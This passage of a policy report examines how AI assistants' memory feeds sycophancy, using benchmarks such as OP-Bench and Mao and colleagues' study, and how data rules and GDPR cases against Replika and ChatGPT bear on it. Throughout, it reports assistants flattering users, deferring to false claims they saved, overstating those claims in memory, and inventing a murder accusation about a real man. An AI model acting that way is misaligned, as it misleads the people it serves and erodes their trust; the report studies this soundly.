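The near-total failure rate is weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, however, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail and kept the ones that worked best. They also gave the automated judge the memories in every test, even when they withheld them from the model, so the judge may have counted some chance agreement as deference.

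*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with and without four kinds of memory system, using 1,700 questions that cover sycophancy, irrelevant personal remarks and repetitive answers. Every model scored lower with every memory system, by 26.2% to 61.1% of its score without memory. For example, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false statements fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44.

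More elaborate memory systems generally did more damage than simple retrieval of past text. Hu and colleagues found that the systems fetched memories even for unrelated questions, and that the models gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. But one kind of sycophancy hardly depended on memory. Without a memory system, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 out of 100 for resisting users' claims about past events that never happened. Adding memory lowered the score to between 14 and 17.

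In both of these benchmarks, researchers supplied the material that memory drew on. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead let the assistant decide what to save. In one of its 1,600 tasks, a user insists that throwing things away is always wrong and praises a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The assistant records this as a preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the assistant tells the client to catalogue every item.

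Across 16 models and two agent programs, agents relied on the user's claim in later answers in 68.1% of runs where they had saved it and 35.6% of runs where they hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning a passing opinion into a fact about the user's life. Saved claims also affected answers to later questions from a different field, where the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved note and 17.8% without one.

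### The share that would disappear without personal data

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a strict data rule could achieve. The calculation takes the rate of bad answers with personal data, subtracts the rate without it, and divides the difference by the rate with it:

share that would disappear = (rate with data − rate without data) ÷ rate with data

The experiment by Jain and colleagues suits this question best because it used real people's records and put the same questions to the same models with and without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy rose by 45 percentage points, from 30% without data to 75% with a memory profile. That increase is 60% of the sycophancy measured with the profile (45 ÷ 75).

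| Model | Sycophantic answers without personal data | With a memory profile | Share that would disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 75% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 69% | 48% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 89% | 18% |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | none detectable |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change | none detectable |

A ban on memory would thus have removed more than half of Gemini's sycophantic answers to these questions, less than a fifth of GPT 4.1 Mini's, and no detectable share of GPT 5.1's. These figures are for removing the whole feature, including the instruction to personalize, so the effect of the data alone may be smaller. They are also estimates from only 38 students and ten questions.

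The shares depend on how often an assistant has relevant data. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the same formula gives (68.1 − 35.6) ÷ 68.1, or 48%, for conversations in which the agent had saved the claim. But agents saved it in only about 40% of runs. The average failure rate over all runs was 48.5%, based on the published results for each model and program. If every run had failed at the 35.6% rate, there would have been about 27% fewer failures.

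Even that figure may be too high, because the agents chose what to save. An agent that readily accepts a claim may be more likely to save it and to repeat it later, with or without a note. Mao and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing runs of the same task, which reduced the gap from 32.5 to 28.4 points.

They also tested something close to a data minimization rule. Before the first chat, they firmly instructed one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save such claims. Saving fell by about two fifths, and the later failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3% in one agent program and from 36.5% to 29.9% in the other, relative reductions of 17% and 18%. The instruction may have made the model more sceptical in general, so some of the improvement might not come from the missing notes.

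Personal data could account for a larger share of the problem as models improve. The newest models Mao and colleagues tested, including GPT-6 Sol, failed much less often than their predecessors. They failed in 16.8% of runs without a saved note and 40.8% of runs with one, so removing the note would prevent about 59% of the failures in the runs that had it. Developers seem to have reduced sycophancy within a conversation faster than they have reduced the effect of memory. However, GPT 5.1's sycophancy in the student experiment didn't depend on personal data at all, so this pattern may not hold for every model.

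Removing data also makes answers less useful. *PersistBench* tested a filter that passed on only memories closely related to the question. The filter reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised the share of cases in which models failed to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%. Users with that filter would have to explain their circumstances again in nearly every conversation where those circumstances mattered.

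Remedies other than deleting the record may also work. Mao and colleagues had users ask the agent to correct or delete its note, and two such requests reduced failures about as much as the instruction not to save, even though around three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes. Telling the agent to treat all its notes as unverified reduced failures further. This suggests that how an assistant treats stored information, which a rule about storage alone would not cover, can matter as much as whether it has any.

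### Harm with no stored data

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) studied how flattery affects people over time. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The researchers reset the chat history after each conversation, so the assistant had no memory of earlier ones.

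Participants who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions afterward than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became relatively more inclined to ask the AI for advice instead of friends and family. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and participants didn't spend less time with other people.

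Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI over the three weeks, although it had no memory of their earlier conversations, so a retention limit would have changed nothing in this experiment. Competition would not necessarily solve the problem either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% preferred to continue with the sycophantic one.

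The assistant learned personal details within each conversation, which data rules generally allow. The experiment had no group whose assistant remembered earlier conversations, so it can't show whether memory would have made the effects larger.

### Months of use, vulnerable people and purchases

Three weeks is short compared with how long people use these products. Salvi and colleagues measured opinions immediately after one debate, and Shen and colleagues after one chat. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants a month later and found that part of the change in opinion had lasted, but those participants had also had only one conversation. Jain and colleagues expect models to mirror users more strongly after more than two weeks. A year of someone's messages might give an assistant evidence of weaknesses that no experimental profile contained.

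The participants were also mostly ordinary volunteers, and Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes subjects such as self-harm. Lawsuits over delusion and suicide concern a small number of people in severe distress, whom researchers can't ethically expose to a manipulative assistant. An average can hide harm to such a group. If stored data moved 2% of users by 20 points on a 100-point scale and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.4 points. That would be consistent with the tiny effect of personalization that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

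Meguellati and colleagues asked which advertisement people preferred and how likely they were to buy, and Shen and colleagues asked what people believed about investing. None of these experiments tracked what people bought or borrowed, so they don't show whether a woman whose assistant remembers her debts and her separation is more likely to take out an expensive loan.

Researchers also know little about the memory systems that people use. Jain and colleagues had to build user profiles themselves because companies don't offer their assistants' memory features through developer interfaces. In a better experiment, researchers would pay a large group of regular users to let them switch memory off for a random half of the group for six months, then compare what the two halves spent, whom they asked for advice and how often their assistant told them they were wrong.

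## What would each data rule change inside an assistant?

The companies behind the largest AI assistants keep many conversations for months or years and use them by default to train new models. Users can change some of this in their settings. A data rule would change it for everyone, but its effect would depend on which copies of a conversation it covered.

### What providers do now

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. Most, but not all, let users opt out of training. Four appeared to train on children's chats. The policies were hard to piece together. OpenAI, for example, spread its rules over at least six documents.

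In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the legal scholar Christakis (2026) compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026 and again found that all of them trained on chats by default. Every provider reserved the right to have people read conversations, and only Gemini warned users about this in the chat interface. In at least two services, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down could allow training on the whole conversation even if the user had opted out.

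Anthropic required existing users who had not picked a training setting by October 8, 2025 to do so before continuing to use Claude. It also extended storage to five years for those who allowed training (Anthropic, 2025).

The storage periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

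| Assistant | Ordinary chats | Copies that can last longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Chats already separated from the account; anything OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Chats that human reviewers have seen: up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the original |
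| Claude | As long as "reasonably necessary"; up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Training copies: up to 5 years; chats flagged for breaking the rules: up to 2 years; the safety scores on those chats: up to 7 years |

The 30 days in this table start when the user deletes a chat. If the woman in the loan example never deletes her March conversation about overdue bills, ChatGPT's standard policy lets OpenAI keep it as long as she has the account.

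Christakis left Meta's assistant out of his comparison because Meta builds it into WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook, and those platforms' data practices matter as much as the chatbot's own policy. Meta also uses conversations with its assistant to target ads.

Companies' rules on advertising are changing quickly. Christakis found that OpenAI had switched ad personalization on by default for users who see ads. In May 2026, Google said it did not use Gemini chats to show ads and promised to tell users if that changed. In October, it updated its privacy policy to let information from a user's Gmail, Photos and Drive shape ads in AI Mode, its conversational search service (Osmundson, *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, 2026). According to Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026), Google doesn't use that content for targeted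 ads by default but may do so once the user connects those apps to certain services. In December, Dosi's *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (2026) described a Google DeepMind job listing that pointed to conversation-based ads in Gemini itself, although Google had not announced such a product.

### What ChatGPT chooses to remember

Memory contains what the system selected from the chat log, which holds everything the user typed. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied that selection in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who used their GDPR right of access to get their histories from OpenAI and donated them. The histories of 65 participants contained a total of 2,050 memory entries.

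Users had asked for only 84 of these entries, or 4%, close to the share that Zaman and Hoque found. Dash and colleagues found that 28% of entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health. About a third of participants had health information in memory, even though OpenAI says in its documentation that ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive details unless the user asks.

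These percentages are rough because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and on the legal categories it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. The 28% figure is also probably too low, because the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and every memory entry belongs to someone's account.

More than half of the entries (52%) described the user's state of mind, usually a wish or a goal, and this is the finding most relevant to manipulation. These labels were more reliable, with 93% agreement between GPT-4o and the annotators. One entry recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. Another noted that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. A rule that banned only entries about health, religion or politics might allow the entry about fear of failure, though it could be more useful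 to a manipulator than a diagnosis.

Most entries were faithful to what users had written. GPT-4o judged that 77% stated or paraphrased the user's own words, 14% followed logically from them, and 9% had little or no support. For example, someone who asked for bands like Nirvana got an entry saying that they liked Nirvana. An accurate profile prevents some bad recommendations, but it would also be more useful to a manipulator.

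Zaman and Hoque classed 41% of the 7,051 memory entries in their own collection as health-related, compared with 21% of conversations. Most of those entries contained only background details such as age or occupation. Others recorded hardship as though it were a lasting trait. One, which the researchers altered to protect the user, recorded that the person's electricity had been disconnected.

### Data minimization: storing less and reading less

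Some ways to store fewer facts already exist as options. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user can confine what the assistant remembers to a single project, so a chat about taxes can't draw on one about a divorce. OpenAI also turns off its newer memory system by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in some regulated workplaces. A data minimization rule could make similar settings the default for everyone, or require the provider to ask before saving anything.

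The health entries in the donated histories suggest that telling the model to be discreet works less well. A filter outside the model could check each proposed entry against a list of permitted subjects before saving it, but someone would have to write the list.

Dash and colleagues built a tool to remove personal details from messages before they reach the provider. It warns users about what an assistant with memory might infer and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. More than 94% of the rewritten messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. The researchers checked that the new wording kept the original meaning, but not whether the answers were equally helpful. Asking how to quit cannabis also still strongly suggests that the user smokes it.

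Running the model on the user's own device goes further because, as Christakis notes, the provider has no conversations to train on, review or use for advertising. But models that fit on a home computer are usually less capable, often lack memory and web access, and require hardware and skills that most people don't have.

On-device processing also solves only part of the problem. It keeps personal data from the company, which helps protect the user from advertisers, but an assistant that stores its notes on her phone can still use them to flatter her or reinforce a false belief.

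Agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act through accounts the user connects, so what they can access matters as much as what they store. An agent allowed to read a whole inbox can come across a payment reminder, a solicitor's letter and a pharmacy receipt while looking for a train ticket. A strict minimization rule might limit it to messages from one sender, for one task, and end its access afterwards.

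Gemini operates food and ride apps inside a virtual phone, and the user confirms the final order, as Rijo reported in *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (2026). These measures partly contain what the agent does, but the confirmation step restricts what it can buy and does not affect what it has already read. Under Google's privacy notice, Gemini's mobile apps may collect data including call and message logs, contacts and screen content.

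Disconnecting an account doesn't undo past access either. According to OpenAI, it stops ChatGPT from reading new data but doesn't delete conversations that already used data from the account. The user has to delete those separately.

### Retention limits: deleting every copy

The simplest retention limit would delete each chat a fixed number of days after the user wrote it. In ChatGPT, that would leave saved memories in place. To remove a fact completely, users have to find it in the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The summary may omit a fact that ChatGPT can still use.

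Deleting only the memory isn't enough either. If a user turns memory off, the old chats remain, and ChatGPT can extract the same facts from them if she turns it back on. Dash and colleagues trained open models on only about 87 memory entries from five users, and the models then produced entries whose similarity in meaning to ChatGPT's was around 0.6, where 1 would be identical. A company that still has the chats can rebuild much of the profile at any time.

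Backups take longer to clear, and OpenAI's may keep files that business customers delete for up to 30 more days. A law can reasonably allow a short delay like this, provided the company repeats the deletion if it restores the backup. Courts can also override a deletion schedule. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had to preserve even deleted and temporary chats during a lawsuit in 2025.

Deletion rules are hardest to apply to trained models. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic keeps it out of future training, but not out of training already under way or models it has already trained. Removing it from those would require retraining or experimental methods for erasing the chat's influence on a model. American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models.

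For the woman asking about a loan, the trace her chats leave in the model matters less than the memory entry. In rare cases the model might repeat a distinctive passage of hers to another user, but training more commonly teaches it general patterns from thousands of people with similar problems. Because deletion works so poorly after training, a law that aims to keep chats out of models has to restrict training on them.

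### Purpose restriction: separating the uses

A company can use a message about debt to answer the person who wrote it, watch for abuse, train a model, find out what keeps people chatting, and choose an ad. A purpose restriction would require a separate justification for each use. In Europe, Google already relies on its contract with the user to answer questions, on its "legitimate interests" to improve its models, and on consent for memory.

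Answering the user is the easiest use of their data to justify, because they asked for it. All the major services continue safety monitoring even when users turn other uses off. Google, for instance, keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, partly to protect users and the public. A purpose restriction could allow this but bar the company from using data kept for safety to develop products.

Training is harder to separate because a single click can start it. If a Gemini user has turned off activity saving but sends feedback on an answer, Google collects the last 24 hours of her chats, including anything the assistant retrieved from connected apps. Trained staff may review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years. If she clicked thumbs-down on bad loan advice, an email from her bank could be included. A stricter rule might let her rate the answer without sharing the rest of the day's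 chats.

Providers rarely list engagement optimization (changes that keep people chatting longer or bring them back more often) as a purpose, but it can happen under broader ones. Google's notice includes measuring performance and understanding how people use its services, which could cover both finding a fault and learning which replies prolong a conversation. Christakis recommends separate controls for safety, analytics and training, but the analytics control would still cover both useful and harmful measurements. A rule against optimizing for engagement would probably have to name the practice, for example by banning companies from training models on session length or using someone's history to decide when to send them a notification.

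Advertising is technically easier to isolate. OpenAI could cut its ad system's access to memory and past chats without changing the assistant's answers, because the two systems are separate. The rule would also have to cover labels derived from chats. Otherwise the ad system could receive a label such as "interested in debt consolidation" without access to any messages. Christakis found that all five providers promise in some form not to sell data, but such promises don't cover this kind of internal use.

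Christakis proposes combining several restrictions in a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects. The company would show no ads in these conversations, not train on them, and allow very little human review. It would also delete them quickly, keep their memory separate, and use encryption to limit what its own staff could see. He thinks this could work at scale but leaves the technical design open. His example is a mode for health and wellbeing, and the woman might not think to use it for a question about interest rates.

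### What a single conversation gives away

Data rules have little effect on what an assistant can infer while a user is talking to it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had language models guess attributes such as age, income and location from comments by 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a writer complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

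The donated ChatGPT histories show how much people reveal to assistants directly. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o search 22,971 messages for personal information and reword any message that contained it. GPT-4o reworded at least 12,784 messages that had not produced a memory entry, which is 56% of the total and about six times the 2,050 messages that had produced one. All of the messages came from conversations in which ChatGPT had saved at least one entry, so they are probably more personal than average.

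This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could predict changes in a person's beliefs from one conversation about as well as from a detailed questionnaire. Speech may reveal even more. Christakis points out that a recording can carry signs of stress and hesitation, and the voices of other people in the room.

A law could forbid the provider from storing such inferences or passing them to advertisers. Forbidding the assistant from making them would often be a mistake, because it has to notice distress to respond with care.

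### The loan under each rule

Suppose the woman chatted with the assistant about the overdue bills on March 10, the insomnia on April 15 and the separation on May 20, and she asks about the loan on June 10. Her question alone reveals that she has card debt. The table shows what other information the assistant would have about her, assuming its memory works well and she has not connected any accounts.

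| Rule | What else the assistant knows on June 10 | What help she loses |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | She has to explain her debts, income and circumstances again |
| 30-day limit on chats and everything derived from them | The separation | Details of her debts and which bills were overdue |
| 30-day limit on chats only | Anything saved in memory, possibly all three facts | Exact wording and figures that memory left out |
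| Indefinite memory | All three facts | Nothing, though some facts may be out of date |
| Indefinite memory with data minimization | Her debts, and perhaps that her household income has changed | Advice that takes account of her sleep or the separation itself |
| Indefinite memory with purpose restriction | All three facts | Nothing in the answer; ads may be less relevant |

The full 30-day limit deletes the March debts, which would help the assistant give good advice, and keeps the separation, which may be the easiest fact to exploit. A 90-day limit would also keep the insomnia but still delete the debts. Retention limits sort information by age, which is a poor guide to how useful or sensitive a fact is.

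Data minimization does better here, but it requires judging what is relevant. The separation matters to the loan if she now has to make the repayments on one income. A provider could record the change in income without the reason for it. Her insomnia has less to do with whether she can afford the loan, so a provider would struggle to justify keeping a record of it for that purpose.

Without memory, the assistant could ask for her card balances, interest rates and income. She could supply these in a minute or two, so the loss may be small for a simple question. It is larger when a task depends on many details. In a demonstration by OpenAI, a user asks what to buy for an underwater camera. ChatGPT explains how to check which parts are compatible when it has no memory, but with memory it recommends a particular flash trigger that fits the user's equipment. The woman might also leave out something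 important, such as the separation, because she doesn't know it matters.

Old information can also make advice worse. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that recommends takeaway restaurants in Singapore after the user has gone home. OpenAI's newer memory system updates such facts as time passes, but it can't account for the woman paying off a card in May unless it receives that information.

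If assistants can look up financial records through connected accounts whenever they need them, a rule about memory alone will miss much of the information they can use. An assistant with no memory but access to her inbox could find her latest card statements in June and have more information about her debts than one that remembered the March chat. Google has added the credit-reporting company Experian to the services Gemini can connect to, as Rijo reported in *Gemini gains 14 third-party apps including Experian and Adobe* (2026).

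The purpose restriction would stop the assistant from using the three earlier chats to target the lender's ad. The assistant could still target the ad based on the word "loan" in her question, unless the rule also covered the current conversation.

### How an auditor could check

Christakis worked from published policies and interface screens, which show what companies have told users but not what their systems do. An auditor could start with Dash and colleagues' method. Volunteers would request their data before and after a retention deadline, and the auditor would look for facts that should have disappeared.

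In the donated histories, researchers could trace each memory entry to the message that triggered it. Auditors may find this harder with ChatGPT's newer memory, which combines material from many conversations into a summary. A regulator could require providers to record the source and date of every fact in such a summary.

Auditors could also plant information. They might use a test account to mention a debt to an invented lender, delete the chat and any related memory, and wait until the deletion deadline has passed. The provider fails the test if the assistant later brings up the lender, but a provider could pass and still have the data. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option, for example, reduces references to a fact without deleting its source.

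An auditor could test advertising in a similar way, by creating pairs of accounts that ask the same question about loans, where only one account in each pair has discussed debt in an earlier chat. If the two sets of accounts consistently saw different ads, the company would have to explain why. Lurie and colleagues' experiment with simulated ChatGPT accounts shows that outsiders can run this kind of study.

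Outside tests can't reach backups, training collections or the copies that human reviewers read, so a regulator would need access to the company's systems to check them. Inspectors could trace a test message through every database that receives it and confirm that deleting it removed every copy. Access records would show whether the advertising system had read from memory, and lists of training data would show whether the company had trained a model on excluded chats.

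### Complying only on paper

A provider could get around a badly written retention limit by keeping the notes extracted from deleted chats, or by restarting the retention period whenever it revises a note. For example, ChatGPT's newer memory can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". If every such revision counts as a new record, a provider under a 30-day limit might never have to delete anything. Legislators could prevent this by giving each derived fact the same expiry date as the message it came from.

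Chats can also escape deletion limits once a company disconnects them from user accounts. OpenAI's 30-day deletion schedule does not cover chats it has already disconnected, and Google disconnects reviewed chats before keeping them for up to three years. But a long conversation about debts, insomnia and a marital separation may identify someone without a name attached. Before exempting such chats from a deletion rule, a regulator could have testers try to identify the people in a sample.

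A company could also comply with a purpose restriction by describing its purposes broadly. "Improving our services" can cover almost any experiment, including one that measures which replies keep lonely users online. An auditor would need to see the target that engineers set for the experiment, since the privacy policy wouldn't reveal it.

Finally, a provider can make users give up an unrelated feature to protect their privacy. Gemini users who turn off saved activity to keep their chats out of training also lose some connected apps. Christakis recommends that providers let people keep their full chat history with training turned off, and apply the same retention period whether training is on or off.

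## What has GDPR enforcement achieved against chatbots?

The GDPR has included versions of data minimization, retention limits and purpose restriction since it took effect in 2018. Italy's data protection authority has used it to fine the companies behind Replika, ChatGPT and Character.AI. Its emergency orders against Replika and ChatGPT led to changes in both products within months. The fines took 19 to 26 months, a court has annulled the largest, and none was for manipulation.

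### What the GDPR requires of an assistant

Article 5 sets out the principles for all processing of personal data. Under purpose limitation, a company may collect data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. The company can still reuse data if it can argue that the new use is compatible with the original purpose. Data minimization restricts the data to what those purposes need. Under storage limitation, a company may not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purposes require, but the rule sets no number of days. OpenAI could argue that keeping the woman's March chat about her debts for as long as she has an account serves her, and a regulator could argue that it does not.

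The accuracy principle requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase false data without delay. Processing must also be lawful, fair and transparent, and companies must be able to prove that they comply.

A company needs one of six legal bases for each use of personal data. Companies that run assistants mostly rely on consent, contract, or legitimate interest. Consent must be freely given and easy to withdraw. A contract with the user covers only the processing the service can't do without. Legitimate interest requires a lawful aim, a real need for the data, and a check that the user's interests don't outweigh the company's.

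The legal basis for processing data can determine whether users have a choice. *Companionship without privacy*, SAICC's essay on companion bots, argues that Replika could not use its contract with users as the basis for personalizing conversations, because it could offer a chatbot without personalization. If so, the company would have to ask for consent, and users could refuse personalization and still use the chatbot.

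GDPR bars companies from processing special categories of data, such as health, sex life, religion and political opinion, without explicit consent or another exemption. The rule is hard to apply to assistants because people volunteer such details during a conversation. Replika's maker argued that users who do so have given explicit consent. The Italian authority cited the rule in its first order against Replika but left it out of the formal charges a year later, so it never ruled on that argument.

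Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design, so a company must build data protection principles into a product when planning it and while running it.

National authorities enforce the GDPR. When a company's processing affects people in several member states, the "one-stop shop" gives the lead to the authority in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment, and that authority must cooperate with the others. If a company has no EU establishment, there is no lead authority, and each national authority can act on its own territory. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple have their European headquarters in Ireland, as the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026) notes, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the main GDPR regulator for much of the industry.

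### Replika

Replika is a companion bot from the San Francisco company Luka. Users can set it up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Based on press reports and its own preliminary checks, the Italian data protection authority (the Garante) ordered Luka on February 2, 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Luka then blocked access from the country. According to the Garante's final decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the service asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and had no way to block someone who said they were a minor.

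In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order on six conditions. Luka had to show users an updated privacy policy, put an age gate on every registration page, stop rejected minors from immediately trying another date of birth, and make it easy for people to access, correct or delete their data. It also had to submit plans for keeping under-18s out and for letting users flag inappropriate replies so that the bot would not repeat them. The last condition concerned the bot's output, although the Garante was enforcing a data law.

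Luka reported in July 2023 that it had met all six. It made users wait 24 hours after failing an age check and began asking them to reconfirm their age if they said in conversation that they were minors. It had already closed sexual conversations to new users. For Italy, it promised to end them altogether and planned a paid "romantic" version that would use payment-card details as a further age check. Some of these safeguards require more personal data, because the company has to scan conversations for signs that a user is a minor or collect card details.

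The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 and announced the fine on May 19. It judged Luka's practices as of the day of the block, more than two years earlier. Luka never replied to the formal charges. It had earlier claimed to have staff in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch regulator the lead authority. But it gave no company name or address there, and the Garante kept the case.

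Two of the three sets of infringements concerned only data. Luka had not said which legal basis covered which use, and its privacy policy didn't mention a basis for developing its language model. Luka later supplied an impact assessment that did mention one, but the document was undated, so it couldn't prove that Luka had chosen that basis before the block. The privacy policy was also available only in English, gave no storage period, and was misleading about transfers to the United States.

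The remaining infringements concerned minors, and here the bot's replies mattered. The Garante objected that children could receive answers unsuited to their development, including sexually explicit ones, but the breach it found was the absence of age checks. *AI*, an English summary of the case from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), lists infringements of Articles 5(1)(a), 5(1)(c), 6, 12, 13, 24 and 25(1). None of these articles prohibits a particular kind of reply. The replies showed why age checks were needed, but Luka could fix this breach by keeping children out, without changing what the bot told adults. The Garante had also mentioned vulnerable people in general, but age checks don't protect adults who are lonely or suicidal.

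The Garante applied the data minimization principle in Article 5(1)(c) to the missing age checks, presumably because a service closed to minors has no need for their data. It did not rule on how much an intimate companion chatbot may record about an adult. It also found no infringement of purpose limitation or storage limitation. It treated the missing storage period as a failure to inform users, which Luka could have fixed by publishing a long storage period.

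Garante Privacy's press release *AI* (2025) announced a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model, including what data it uses and whether it anonymizes that data. It also reported that Replika's current age checks still had several shortcomings. Luka challenged the fine in court, and the Garante's website still listed the challenge as pending in May 2026.

### ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) traces the Italian case to press coverage of that incident. On March 30, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On April 11, it suspended the ban and ordered measures including an information campaign in the Italian media.

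The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million on November 2. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March breach to it, identify a legal basis before training its models on personal data, inform people properly, check users' ages or carry out the campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. As in the Replika case, the charge about age checks was partly about the content of answers. In a statement quoted in Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024), the Garante warned of "exposing children under 13 to inappropriate responses".

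OpenAI challenged the decision in court, raising ten objections. On March 21, 2025, the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, it annulled the whole decision. The court's reasons, published on May 28, deal only with jurisdiction. It accepted OpenAI's first objection and did not examine the other nine, so it never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

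The case depended on when Ireland became responsible for OpenAI. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so any national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised this as its EU establishment on February 15, 2024. The Garante had opened its proceedings three weeks before that recognition but did not decide until nearly nine months after it. The court held that the Garante should have handed the file to Ireland in February.

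The Garante had sent Ireland the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished, arguing that Ireland's new role did not cover them retroactively. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which proceedings move to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. According to the opinion, such questions "mainly" involve continuing violations, which the court took to mean that they could also involve finished ones. The court added that an authority would otherwise have to examine the merits of a violation before knowing whether it had the power to do so. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin.

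In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations, so that the file "merely changes hands". In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and the Italian lawyer Giulio Monga doubt that it can, arguing that a lead authority gets its power from the company's establishment in its country, and that OpenAI's conduct at launch was over before the company had an Irish establishment. The judgment explains why Italy lost authority over the case, but not how Ireland gained it. The clearest example is the unreported breach, because the 72-hour reporting deadline passed about a day before OpenAI's Irish subsidiary existed.

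If Christakis and Monga are right, a company could launch across Europe without an office there, wait while several authorities open investigations, and then set up an office in a country of its choice before any of them finishes. They give the example of the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately. The court's rule is simple to apply, and it prevents several authorities from claiming the lead over the same conduct. But the EDPB also meant it to prevent cases in which no authority considers itself responsible, and the judgment may have created such a case.

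A single judge issued this ruling at first instance. The Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation, as PPC Land noted in June 2026, though there seem to be no public reports that it has. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice should settle the question. Canadian regulators also examined ChatGPT's early data practices and found in May 2026 that OpenAI had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, according to PPC Land.

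### False statements as inaccurate data

Data protection law can regulate an assistant's output more directly through the accuracy principle. If a chatbot states something false about an identifiable person, that statement is arguably inaccurate personal data, which the company must correct or erase.

In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block some answers about him, which would also have suppressed accurate ones. In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it had falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons. The story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Cross-Border Data Forum's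 *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) mentions a Polish complaint by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik that also concerned invented biographical details.

People who file these complaints are asking a data regulator to deal with false statements about them, which is usually a job for a defamation court. They don't have to prove financial loss or damage to their reputation, and a wrong birthday is enough. But the remedy is mainly correction or deletion. OpenAI's answer shows that this is difficult in practice, because a trained model contains no entry for a birthday that an engineer could edit.

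The principle should work better against false memory entries, such as one that records a few bad nights as a sleep disorder, because a company can edit those.

The principle covers only facts about people. The woman in the loan example could invoke it if the assistant wrongly told her that she had missed a payment, but not if it told her that an expensive loan was cheap, because that false statement would be about the loan. Most flattery also falls outside the principle, since telling someone that they were right in an argument with their sister is an opinion. Manipulation can fall outside it too, because it can rely entirely on accurate facts, such as a person's real fear of failure.

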